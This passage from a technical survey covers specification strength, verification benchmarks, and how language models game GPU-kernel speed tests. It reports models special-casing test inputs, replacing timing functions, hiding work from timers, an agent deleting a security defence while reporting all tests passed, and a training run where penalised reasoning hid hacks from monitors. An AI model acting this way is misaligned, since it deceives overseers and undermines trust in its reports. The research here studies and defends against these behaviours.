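A specification is infeasible if A(x) is empty for some x in X, since no program can then satisfy it. The specification is weak with only the order clause and strong with both clauses. If the precondition required the list to have fewer than five items and more than ten, no list could meet it, so the specification would be vacuous and every program would satisfy it.

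Vacuous specifications occur in practice. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) tested Houdini, an older tool that generates many candidate clauses from templates and discards those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini keeps contradictory ones. On a benchmark of 120 Java methods, 94.2% of Houdini's specifications passed the verifier, a higher share than for any of the language models. But in 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

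A specification's strength depends only on its formula, so it doesn't show whether the formula expresses what somebody wanted. If someone wants records sorted by date and doesn't care about the order of records with the same date, a weak specification that allows either order is correct. If they want ascending order, a specification that demands descending order is wrong, though it is just as strong as one that demands ascending order. Silva and colleagues found a similar case in a benchmark, where the specification fixed a single behaviour that didn't match the task's description.

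### Certificates of strength and weakness

DafnyCert works on programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. To show that a specification is strong, it writes a small extra method that calls the original method twice on the same input, and has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny analyses each call using only the called method's specification, not its code, so a successful proof means that the specification allows at most one output for each input. The original method's own proof shows that there is at least one. DafnyCert also has Dafny try to prove "false" at the end of the extra method. If that proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and DafnyCert rejects the certificate. This check catches some vacuous specifications, but not necessarily all.

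If the equality proof fails, DafnyCert looks for a program that meets the same specification but gives different outputs. It changes the original program, for example by swapping two items in a list or replacing the whole body with default values, and keeps the versions that Dafny still proves correct. It then runs these versions and the original on up to 200 inputs. A single difference in output shows that the specification is weak.

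One of the methods calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, it returns 462. Its specification, which the benchmark had listed as strong, required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 also passed.

Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and it produced certificates for 3,570 of them. They completed four of the rest by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the other 336. A separate validator rechecks every certificate using Dafny, so nobody has to trust the agent. In all, 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong.

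The benchmarks' own labels were often wrong. In one benchmark, a language model had written two specifications for each problem, one meant to be strong and one meant to be weak. Among files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications meant to be strong were weak. People had labelled the other benchmark by hand, and their labels were more accurate. These labels conflicted with the certificates for 20 of 218 methods, and 19 of those were weak specifications labelled strong. Both benchmarks consist of small, self-contained exercises, so these rates may not carry over to industrial code.

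### A patch that disabled deduplication

Experts write weak specifications too. Silva and colleagues recall IronFleet, a verified system also written in Dafny. In IronFleet, several servers keep copies of the same data, and a client that gets no reply may send its request again. The servers need to recognise the duplicate, or they might carry out the same payment twice. IronFleet's program did recognise duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. A small patch turned off the duplicate check, and the patched program still passed verification.

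The patch comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes their conclusion that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the code that connects the verified part to everything else. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the verified protocols.

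The program could distinguish repeated requests from new ones, so the messages contained the information needed to do this. A specification that records those messages could therefore have required deduplication by adding one clause.

### Testing a specification on examples

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An agent reads each problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. On a set of hidden tests, the specification must accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For each test, the evaluator first tries to prove whether the specification accepts or rejects it. If that fails, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary code and runs it.

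Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the number 20 first appears at position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that only requires a 20 at the returned position would also accept 3, and a hidden test that pairs this input with the wrong answer 3 exposes the mistake. Most such tests come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break other people's solutions that had already passed the official tests.

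Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had left out the cases a specification should reject, so many of its failures were specifications that allowed too much. It could often solve problems it had specified wrongly, writing correct Python programs for 153 of 187 such problems. It was less reliable at judging its own specifications, and approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

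All these models are several months old, and more recent results on short problems look better. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) report in *SpecGuard* that 180 of 187 generated specifications for competition-style tasks were provably equivalent to versions written by people.

Misu and colleagues' Spec-Harness also uses examples, but gives separate scores for preconditions and postconditions that are too strict or too loose. In one case, a Java program swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model's postcondition required only that a lower-case letter produce some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would pass. The model's precondition excluded "+", which the program handles correctly. The verifier accepted this specification. The postcondition needs to be stricter and the precondition looser, which a single overall score would not show.

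One study scored 14,936 specifications that six language models and two older tools had written and a Java verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% had a postcondition that accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs tested and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

The scores were also useful as feedback. On 120 tasks, the share of specifications that met this standard rose from 60% to 75% for OpenAI's Codex agent and from 52% to 62% for Claude Code, measured on examples the agents hadn't seen. But the share of Claude Code's specifications that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74%. A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, and each agent had only ten tool calls per task.

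### Comparing with a reference

Unlike a set of examples, a logical comparison with a trusted specification covers all possible inputs. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. Five models, running in four agent systems, made 13,716 attempts at 762 Rust tasks, and Verus accepted just over half.

One check looks for preconditions that are never true and postconditions that are always true. Another runs the specification on examples, of which there are 11,641 in all. The last compares the generated precondition P and postcondition Q with a reference pair P₀ and Q₀, by trying to prove four implications:

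P₀ ⇒ P, P ⇒ P₀, Q ⇒ Q₀, Q₀ ⇒ Q.

If all four hold, the specifications are equivalent. Each failure suggests a particular difference. One task was to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated postcondition required the result to have the right length but not to belong to the collection. For a collection containing only [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. This breaks Q ⇒ Q₀, because Q allows an output that Q₀ forbids.

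Only 42.3% of the accepted specifications that Wang and colleagues could score passed all three checks. Even among the specifications that passed every example, the researchers could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. These figures probably overstate the number of bad specifications, since the prover may fail to find a proof even when a specification is correct. A failed proof was the only evidence against 55% of the specifications that failed a check.

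Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the reference specifications as suspicious and, after review, considered 36 of them probably defective. One reference, for finding the smallest number in an array, didn't require the answer to be in the array. Eleven generated specifications did require it, so they failed the comparison. Ten of the eleven were equivalent to the corrected reference.

### Two formalisations of one text

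Without a reference, one can have two models formalise the same text separately and see whether they agree. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, did this with the eligibility rules of 96 clinical trials. One model turned the rules into a logical condition in Dafny. The other wrote a program from the same text to decide who is eligible, without seeing the first model's numerical limits. Dafny then checked whether the program always gave the same answer as the condition. For example, if one model wrote "age ≥ 18" and the other "age > 18", the two would disagree about anyone aged exactly 18.

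| Model that wrote the condition | Model that wrote the program | Agreed | Contradicted each other | One missed some rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

Some of this disagreement comes from the design. Maji told the first model to follow the wording literally and the second to infer limits the text only implied. Two careful people might also contradict each other if they were given those instructions.

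Agreement can be just as misleading. In an earlier version of the experiment, 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt, but both models had received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, so they had no opportunity to read it differently. In the main experiment, one program passed by calling the condition it was supposed to reproduce, which Dafny allows. Two models that read the text independently can also make the same mistake.

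### Checking a task before an agent attempts it

SpecGuard compares a task's description with its tests. If the two contradict each other, a coding agent can pass the tests only by ignoring the description. In one of Biyani and Dvijotham's trials, the description required a particular defence against attacks on users' login sessions, but an altered test was incompatible with that defence. The agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed.

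SpecGuard uses three agents. The first reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as an executable Lean function. The second translates the tests into Lean. The third connects the two so that the function receives each test's inputs. Suppose the description specifies an ascending sort, but a test requires [3, 2, 1] for the input [3, 1, 2]. The function returns [1, 2, 3], and Lean proves that no program can satisfy both the specification and the test.

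Biyani and Dvijotham took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, and altered their tests to contradict the task descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard found 57.0% of the conflicts and proved most of them (51.1% of all conflicts). It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% of tasks and was inconclusive in the rest. SpecGuard found the most conflicts, 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5.

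For comparison, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge directly whether there was a conflict, and took the majority of five answers. It was never inconclusive. It missed 39.8% of the conflicts and found the other 60.2%, slightly more than SpecGuard found with the same model. It also raised false alarms on only 2.3% of unaltered tasks, compared with 6.0% for SpecGuard. However, SpecGuard usually reports when it can't determine whether there is a conflict, and other people can check its proofs.

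A proof shows only that the two translations conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of the translations behind successful proofs and judged 52 faithful, 2 too weak and 6 spurious. They also examined 99 wrong verdicts. In 69% of these, the mistake was in connecting the specification to the tests, and none of the mistakes came from Lean's proof checking. Of 22 genuine conflicts from recent GitHub projects, SpecGuard found 9 (8 with proofs), missed 1 and was inconclusive on 12.

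### Better formulas and new observables

Nobody can compare a formula directly with what a person wants, so all these methods compare it with something else that somebody wrote down, which has its own level of abstraction.

The Codeforces tests contain inputs and outputs, so a specification can pass all of them without setting a limit on running time. The tests are also finite, so they can miss errors. Wang and colleagues altered 943 specifications in known ways, and their own examples caught 771 of the changes. In one task, the examples missed the deletion of the clause N > 0 because every invalid input also broke another clause, so the specification still rejected it.

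References can share the limits of the language they are written in. Three of the 36 probable defects that Wang and colleagues found involved properties that a Verus specification can't express. Maji's two models had to choose variables from the same fixed list and skip any rule without a numerical limit. If a trial excluded pregnant patients, both models would omit that rule and could still agree perfectly. DafnyCert's certificates of strength are similarly limited. They mean that a specification allows only one output for each input, where "output" covers the returned values and any data the method may change, but not its running time.

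As before, the level of abstraction includes everything the checker records. This definition separates faults that a better formula would fix from those that require the checker to record something new.

| Fault | What the specification can refer to | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A sorting function may return an empty list | Input and output lists | Add the permutation clause |
| A ladder may get no new rungs | Rung heights, maximum step, answer | State which number is correct |
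| Servers may carry out a request twice | Requests and their effects | Forbid the second execution |
| A sorting function may take a year | Input and output lists | Record the running time |
| A sorting function may send the list elsewhere | Input and output lists | Record network traffic |
| A trial may admit patients it should exclude | Numerical measurements | Record the missing characteristic |

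The tools are good at finding faults like the first three, where the formula constrains its existing variables too loosely. Better models and larger sets of examples should make these faults less common. The last three are harder to find, because a specification can be strong, match its reference and pass every example while leaving out the feature that matters. Someone has to notice the omission, as with lean-zip's archive parser, which had no theorems.

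SpecGuard can sometimes hint that a specification leaves something out, because its two translations don't have to use the same variables. If a test depends on something that the specification's inputs and outputs can't represent, the connecting step marks the test as unsupported. But SpecGuard's specifications cover only input and output values, not side effects or the interaction of concurrent programs. In 51 of the 349 altered tasks, the test concerned behaviour that the description didn't mention, so even a perfect translation of the description couldn't have shown which result was right.

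## GPU programs written by language models to pass a speed test

A specification that covers only inputs and outputs would accept a correct sorting function that takes a year to run. Programs for graphics processors (GPUs) are mainly meant to be fast, so testers measure their running time as well as checking their output. Language models now write such programs, and some of their best times have come from programs that skipped the computation they were supposed to perform.

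Neural networks run as long sequences of small GPU programs, such as one that multiplies two tables of numbers. Programmers call these programs kernels, but they are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant or an operating system. Writing fast ones takes rare expertise. In the usual test, a language model receives a reference computation in PyTorch and rewrites it as a GPU program that should give the same outputs in less time. Software called a test harness runs and scores each submission to determine whether the model has succeeded.

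### What the harness records

KernelBench, a widely used collection of 250 such problems, has a typical harness. The harness compiles the submitted program, generates random inputs in which most numbers lie between 0 and 1, and compares the program's outputs with PyTorch's. It tolerates small differences, because adding floating-point numbers in another order changes the rounding. It then runs the program several more times, measures the time between a start marker and an end marker, and divides PyTorch's time by the program's time to get the speedup.

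The observables are therefore the outputs for a few sample inputs and the time between the markers. The harness doesn't record:

- the outputs for any other input
- the precision of the intermediate calculations
- whether the program computed its answer during this run or had stored it earlier
- any work that the program does outside the markers.

### A 374-fold speedup

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a GPT-5.5 program that used the first of these gaps. The task was to compute ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test input was a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, none of them negative. If the input had exactly these dimensions, the program returned it unchanged; otherwise it computed ReLU normally. The harness accepted the outputs and recorded a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark.

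KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, so GPT-5.5 had both their size and their range. In refinement calculus, a fact that a program may rely on is called a precondition. If the caller guarantees that no number is negative, returning the input is a correct refinement of ReLU and an excellent optimisation. Zhang and colleagues treat the size as a precondition, but not the range. One program with a loop written for exactly 64 channels ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, and human experts write such loops too. Excluding the range is reasonable because ReLU doesn't change non-negative numbers, so a version that works only on them is useless.

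On the test input, the false ReLU and a real one give the same output. Testing a negative number adds an observable that distinguishes them, as testing it on a second chip would have done for Thompson's circuit.

Developers also use such scores to train models. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave an incorrect program a reward of 0 and a correct one a reward of

0.3 + (PyTorch's time ÷ the program's time).

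Under an uncapped speed reward, a program that matches PyTorch earns 1.3, while a 374-fold speedup would earn 374.3. The researchers who used this reward describe gaming as prevalent, for instance by copying the reference computation instead of writing a GPU program, and they added strict rules against it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that levels off at 1, giving about 0.55 for matching the baseline, 0.77 for doubling its speed and almost exactly 1 for a 374-fold speedup. This removes most of the extra reward for absurd speedups, but a large false speedup would still earn more than a smaller real one. This team also needed separate checks for gaming.

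### Correcting the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026. Each model made five attempts at every problem, and the fastest correct attempt counted. The researchers then corrected the benchmark in two ways.

The first correction changed the reference time. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a mode called TF32 that multiplies matrices up to eight times as fast by rounding numbers more coarsely, with negligible loss of accuracy for neural networks. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench had left it off, so a submission could look fast just by using it. The harness timed the submission correctly but compared it with the wrong reference time, so the problem was a wrong specification, not too coarse a level of abstraction.

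The second correction added three sets of inputs, made by multiplying the original inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. A program that failed on any set counted as wrong, and its speed no longer contributed to the average. GPT-5.5's false ReLU failed on the negated inputs.

Together, the corrections cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the seven models averaged above 1 after the corrections. The effect of each correction depended on the type of problem. For single operations, the new inputs cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new reference time cut it further to 0.90. For chains of several operations, the new reference time alone cut it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it by only another 0.03.

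Zhang and colleagues also counted the problems that each correction affected. On 53 of the 250, the new reference time cut some model's speedup by at least half. On 29 others, the new inputs exposed a wrong program, and on 6 both happened. So the unfair comparison explains more of the apparent speedup than gaming does. Some of the errors on those 29 problems were also honest mistakes. For example, one program computed a variance with a formula that is accurate enough for inputs between 0 and 1, but its outputs were off by up to 0.24 when the inputs were three times as large.

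Three more problems had a defect that no choice of inputs could reveal, because their correct output is always zero. One of them replaces every positive number with 0 and then every negative number with 0. GPT-5.5 returned zeros for all three, with speedups of 34, 71 and 235. Zhang and colleagues removed these problems from the benchmark because they wanted to measure skill at writing GPU programs, and a check on outputs can't require a program to do unnecessary work.

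### What NVIDIA's harness flagged

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. They ran agents on it for several rounds, letting them build on correct programs from the previous round. The harness and a language model that reviewed the code flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions | What it relied on |
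|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision and converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% | Unrecorded precision |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% | Control over the record itself |
| Ran work on a separate queue that the timer ignored | 100 | 2.5% | Work outside the timed window |
| Returned a stored result | 67 | 1.6% | Unrecorded history of earlier runs |
| Rarer types | 29 | 0.7% | Stored results or work outside the window |

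Replacing the timing functions is reward tampering. Recording more features doesn't help if the program can alter those records too, so the harness has to protect its own measurements.

The most common type, lowering precision to gain speed, is also the most debatable. Zhang and colleagues treat one such reduction, TF32, as normal practice that the reference should share. Lin and colleagues usually treat lower precision as gaming, but they allow it if the inputs and outputs keep the required format and the result stays within a tight tolerance. The two groups intend different goals, so one could accept a program that the other rejects.

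### When a score is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when optimising a proxy, a stand-in for the true goal, could make things worse. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J(π) is the average total reward that it earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

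J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the second option is worth twice as much, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. The omitted room is worth only 1, and any two options of unequal value differ by at least 1, so leaving it out can't reverse their order.

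This changes if the robot can choose at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time is worth 1.5 on average but scores only 0.5 on the proxy. A policy that cleans only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The theorem generalises this. If every random policy is available, a proxy and a true reward are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, random policies can make some small change in those frequencies that raises one sum and lowers the other.

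The theorem is relevant to GPU benchmarks because a language model is a random policy that writes each possible program with some probability. The false ReLU had already shown that KernelBench's score was hackable. By the theorem, closing such gaps one at a time leaves the score hackable until it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does. This doesn't imply that training will find a harmful change or that the harm will be large. The theorem also assumes that every policy is available, which isn't true of a model with a fixed design. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable pair of reward functions exists for any finite set of policies, but a given benchmark's score and true goal may not be such a pair.

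*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive and argues that hacking should mean falling below some threshold of true reward. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, the proxy must first be correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the model before training, a trained model that occasionally cheats but writes more useful programs on average would pass this test. It would still fail the test of Skalse and colleagues if some other policy had a lower score and a higher true reward.

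### More measurements and hidden inputs

Lin and colleagues responded to the flagged submissions by adding safeguards to their test harness. It counts the program's threads, checks that the timing functions are the original ones, and gives every run fresh copies of its inputs. It also bans extra queues, which submissions had used to hide work from the timer but which also have legitimate uses. New exploits still turn up occasionally, so a person reviews every program before it becomes a baseline for later scores.

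Testing on hidden inputs takes fewer resources, but four sets can't cover every case. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 programs that passed all four sets and still ran faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six programs. Two of these were ordinary specialisations for a known size, and the researchers counted the other four as gaming.

One of the four programs computed an average over a large table but paired the numbers with the wrong labels. On random data this hardly changed the average, even when the inputs were multiplied by 3 or −1. Another program multiplied a row of 32,768 numbers one by one and stopped when the running product was exactly 0. This is hard to call wrong, because 0 times any finite number is 0, so the output could differ only if an infinite or undefined value came later. However, the program's speed doesn't generalise. The harness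 times programs only on the original inputs, which are between 0 and 1 and shrink the product to 0 within about 150 steps.

The count of four may also be too low, because one reviewer alone flagged eight programs that had wrong algebra but happened to produce outputs within the tolerance.

The four shortcuts disappeared when the models tried again without seeing the code that generates the test inputs, though this added no information to the check. Hiding the code also hides the exact sizes that legitimate programs use to run faster. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model could anticipate their four fixed sets, or adapt to them if it learned which ones it had failed.

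### Limits set by the hardware

A GPU can do only so many operations and move only so much data per second. Lin and colleagues use this to calculate the shortest possible time for each problem:

T_min = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

A program that appears to beat this limit is inspected more closely. Checking against the limit would have exposed the false ReLU without testing it on negative inputs. Reading 1.6 billion four-byte numbers and writing them back moves about 12.9 gigabytes. The GPUs in that study move at most 4.8 terabytes per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a 374-fold speedup to be real, PyTorch would have had to take at least a second to do the same job.

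The limit also gives a better score than speedup does. Lin and colleagues score a program that takes time T as

(T_base − T_min) ÷ ((T − T_min) + (T_base − T_min)),

where T_base is the time of a strong existing program. Matching that program earns 0.5 and reaching the limit earns 1, so there is no reward for going faster than the hardware can.

But a shortcut that stays within the limit goes undetected. If T_min is 50 and T_base is 100, a program that cuts its time to 60 by secretly lowering precision scores 0.83, the same as one that reaches 60 at the required precision. The calculation also uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so it would wrongly flag a program that returned zeros for one of the three problems whose answer is always zero.

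### Testing inside a complete application

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts each generated program into the software that would use it. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to PyTorch and to two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. A submission succeeds if it does as well as the developers' version on unit tests (small tests of one component), doesn't make the AI model less accurate, and keeps response times within about 2% of the developers' version.

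On average across five model configurations, 43.23% of submissions passed all the unit tests, but only 18.71% succeeded overall. Some of the difference is due to the demanding speed standard, since the developers' versions had been through expert review. But fewer than half of the submissions that passed every unit test preserved the AI model's accuracy.

In one case, a generated program added partial sums in an order that varied from run to run and rounded them differently from the original. Each error was tiny, and the program passed every unit test. But the errors accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of steps, and the AI model got worse at school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues argue that no tolerance in a unit test could settle such cases, because the acceptable error depends on the application. The same program may be fine in a small model that writes short answers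 and harmful in a large one that writes long answers. A check on the program alone is too coarse because it can't distinguish between these uses.

They also argue that their benchmark resists gaming. A separate process measures the time from request to response, so work on a hidden queue either counts towards that time or arrives too late to be used. A stored result would soon be wrong, because the inputs keep changing. This argument is plausible, but it rests on the design, and they didn't test it by attacking the benchmark. Like a proof that joins all the layers of a system, the method checks only what matters at the top, but unlike a proof it covers only the requests that someone tried. It also takes a lot of work to set up, which helps explain why there are 31 tasks and not 250.

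### How often current agents cheat

The models in these studies are no longer the newest. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

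The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
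| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found higher rates for older OpenAI models on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated or tried to in 67 of 475 runs. The tasks and definitions differ, so the two sets of figures don't measure a trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive.

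Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on six frontier models working in teams. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Cheating is also hard to count because human and automated reviewers both miss cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts in tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This method does not give a reliable count of other shortcuts that agents find.

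A low rate of cheating per attempt offers less protection when someone makes many attempts and keeps the fastest. Suppose 0.8% of attempts at a GPU program were cheats, independently of one another. Five attempts would include a cheat about 4% of the time, but a hundred would include one about 55% of the time. A cheat that the harness missed would often have the best time and be selected.

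## Checking a model's written reasoning and internal activity

The test harnesses in the previous section record what a submitted program does. Developers can record more when they test a language model. Most current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can also read the numbers inside the network while it works. Both records might expose a shortcut that isn't visible in the final answer. But written reasoning can become less informative once it affects the reward, as a training run that Google described in October 2026 shows.

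### A penalty on the written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The figures come from the safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

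- terms related to reward hacking (specification gaming during training) became 61% less frequent
- features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common
- the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A small calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time and a shortcut always succeeds. Suppose also that success scores 1 and mentioning a shortcut subtracts 0.7.

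| Attempt | Average reward for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it earns a higher reward. If the penalty depended on the shortcut itself, taking the shortcut would earn 0.3 whether or not the model mentioned it, and honest work would earn more.

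The 61% drop is in the use of suspicious words, and it doesn't mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. The share of hacks it mentioned fell less, from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 80 of those 126, compared with 89 of every 100 at the start, so the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have thought that hacking had more than halved.

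In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since reinforcement learning can increase gaming without any such penalty, as it did in the open models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. The figures also don't show that the model intended to conceal anything, because training makes higher-reward behavior more common, and leaving out mentions of hacking earned more reward in this case.

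An honest attempt and a hack that the model doesn't mention can come with the same written reasoning, so no rule based on the reasoning alone can accept one and reject the other. Google could count the unmentioned hacks only because it also examined the solutions. At the start of the run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks, so its reasoning was a fairly good guide to whether it had hacked, but the reasoning had become a worse guide by the end.

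Google gives this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That removes one source of the problem, but written reasoning may become less informative for other reasons. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, which nobody knew when it was released because the benchmark that measures this didn't exist yet.

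### When an algorithm describes a network

The activity inside a network is a finer level of abstraction than the text it produces. This activity is a very long list of numbers, so finding out, for example, whether a model is checking its answer or copying it requires a way to translate those numbers into simpler terms. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a translation is correct.

Two algorithms can add the numbers a, b and c in different ways. One computes S = a + b and returns S + c. The other computes T = b + c and returns a + T. They give the same output for every input, so behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish them. They differ in what would happen if someone changed the intermediate value partway through.

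Now take a network with two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = a + b + 2c
h₂ = a + b − 2c
y = (3h₁ + h₂) ÷ 4

The output is always a + b + c. Neither neuron holds S, but S = (h₁ + h₂) ÷ 2 and c = (h₁ − h₂) ÷ 4, so the two neurons together hold both numbers.

We can test whether the network uses the first algorithm by running it on (1, 2, 3) but replacing S with the value it has for another input, (4, 5, 1). That value is 9, so the algorithm's output would be 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, S = 9 and c = 3 correspond to h₁ = 15 and h₂ = 3. The network's output is then (45 + 3) ÷ 4 = 12, which matches the algorithm's. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

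A wrong translation fails the same test. If someone believed that h₁ alone stored S, they would copy h₁ = 11 from the second run and leave h₂ at −3. The network would then return 7.5 instead of 12.

The second algorithm doesn't fit this network under any translation of the network's hidden neurons. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give h₁ = 9 and h₂ = −3, so any function of the hidden neurons returns the same value for both inputs, but T is 5 for the first and 4 for the second.

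Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω translate interventions. The algorithm describes the network if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. Intervening on the network and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening on the algorithm. The map τ does the same job as the abstraction map in the first section, but it has to satisfy a stricter requirement. The two descriptions must agree about what would happen after a change as well as about what does happen.

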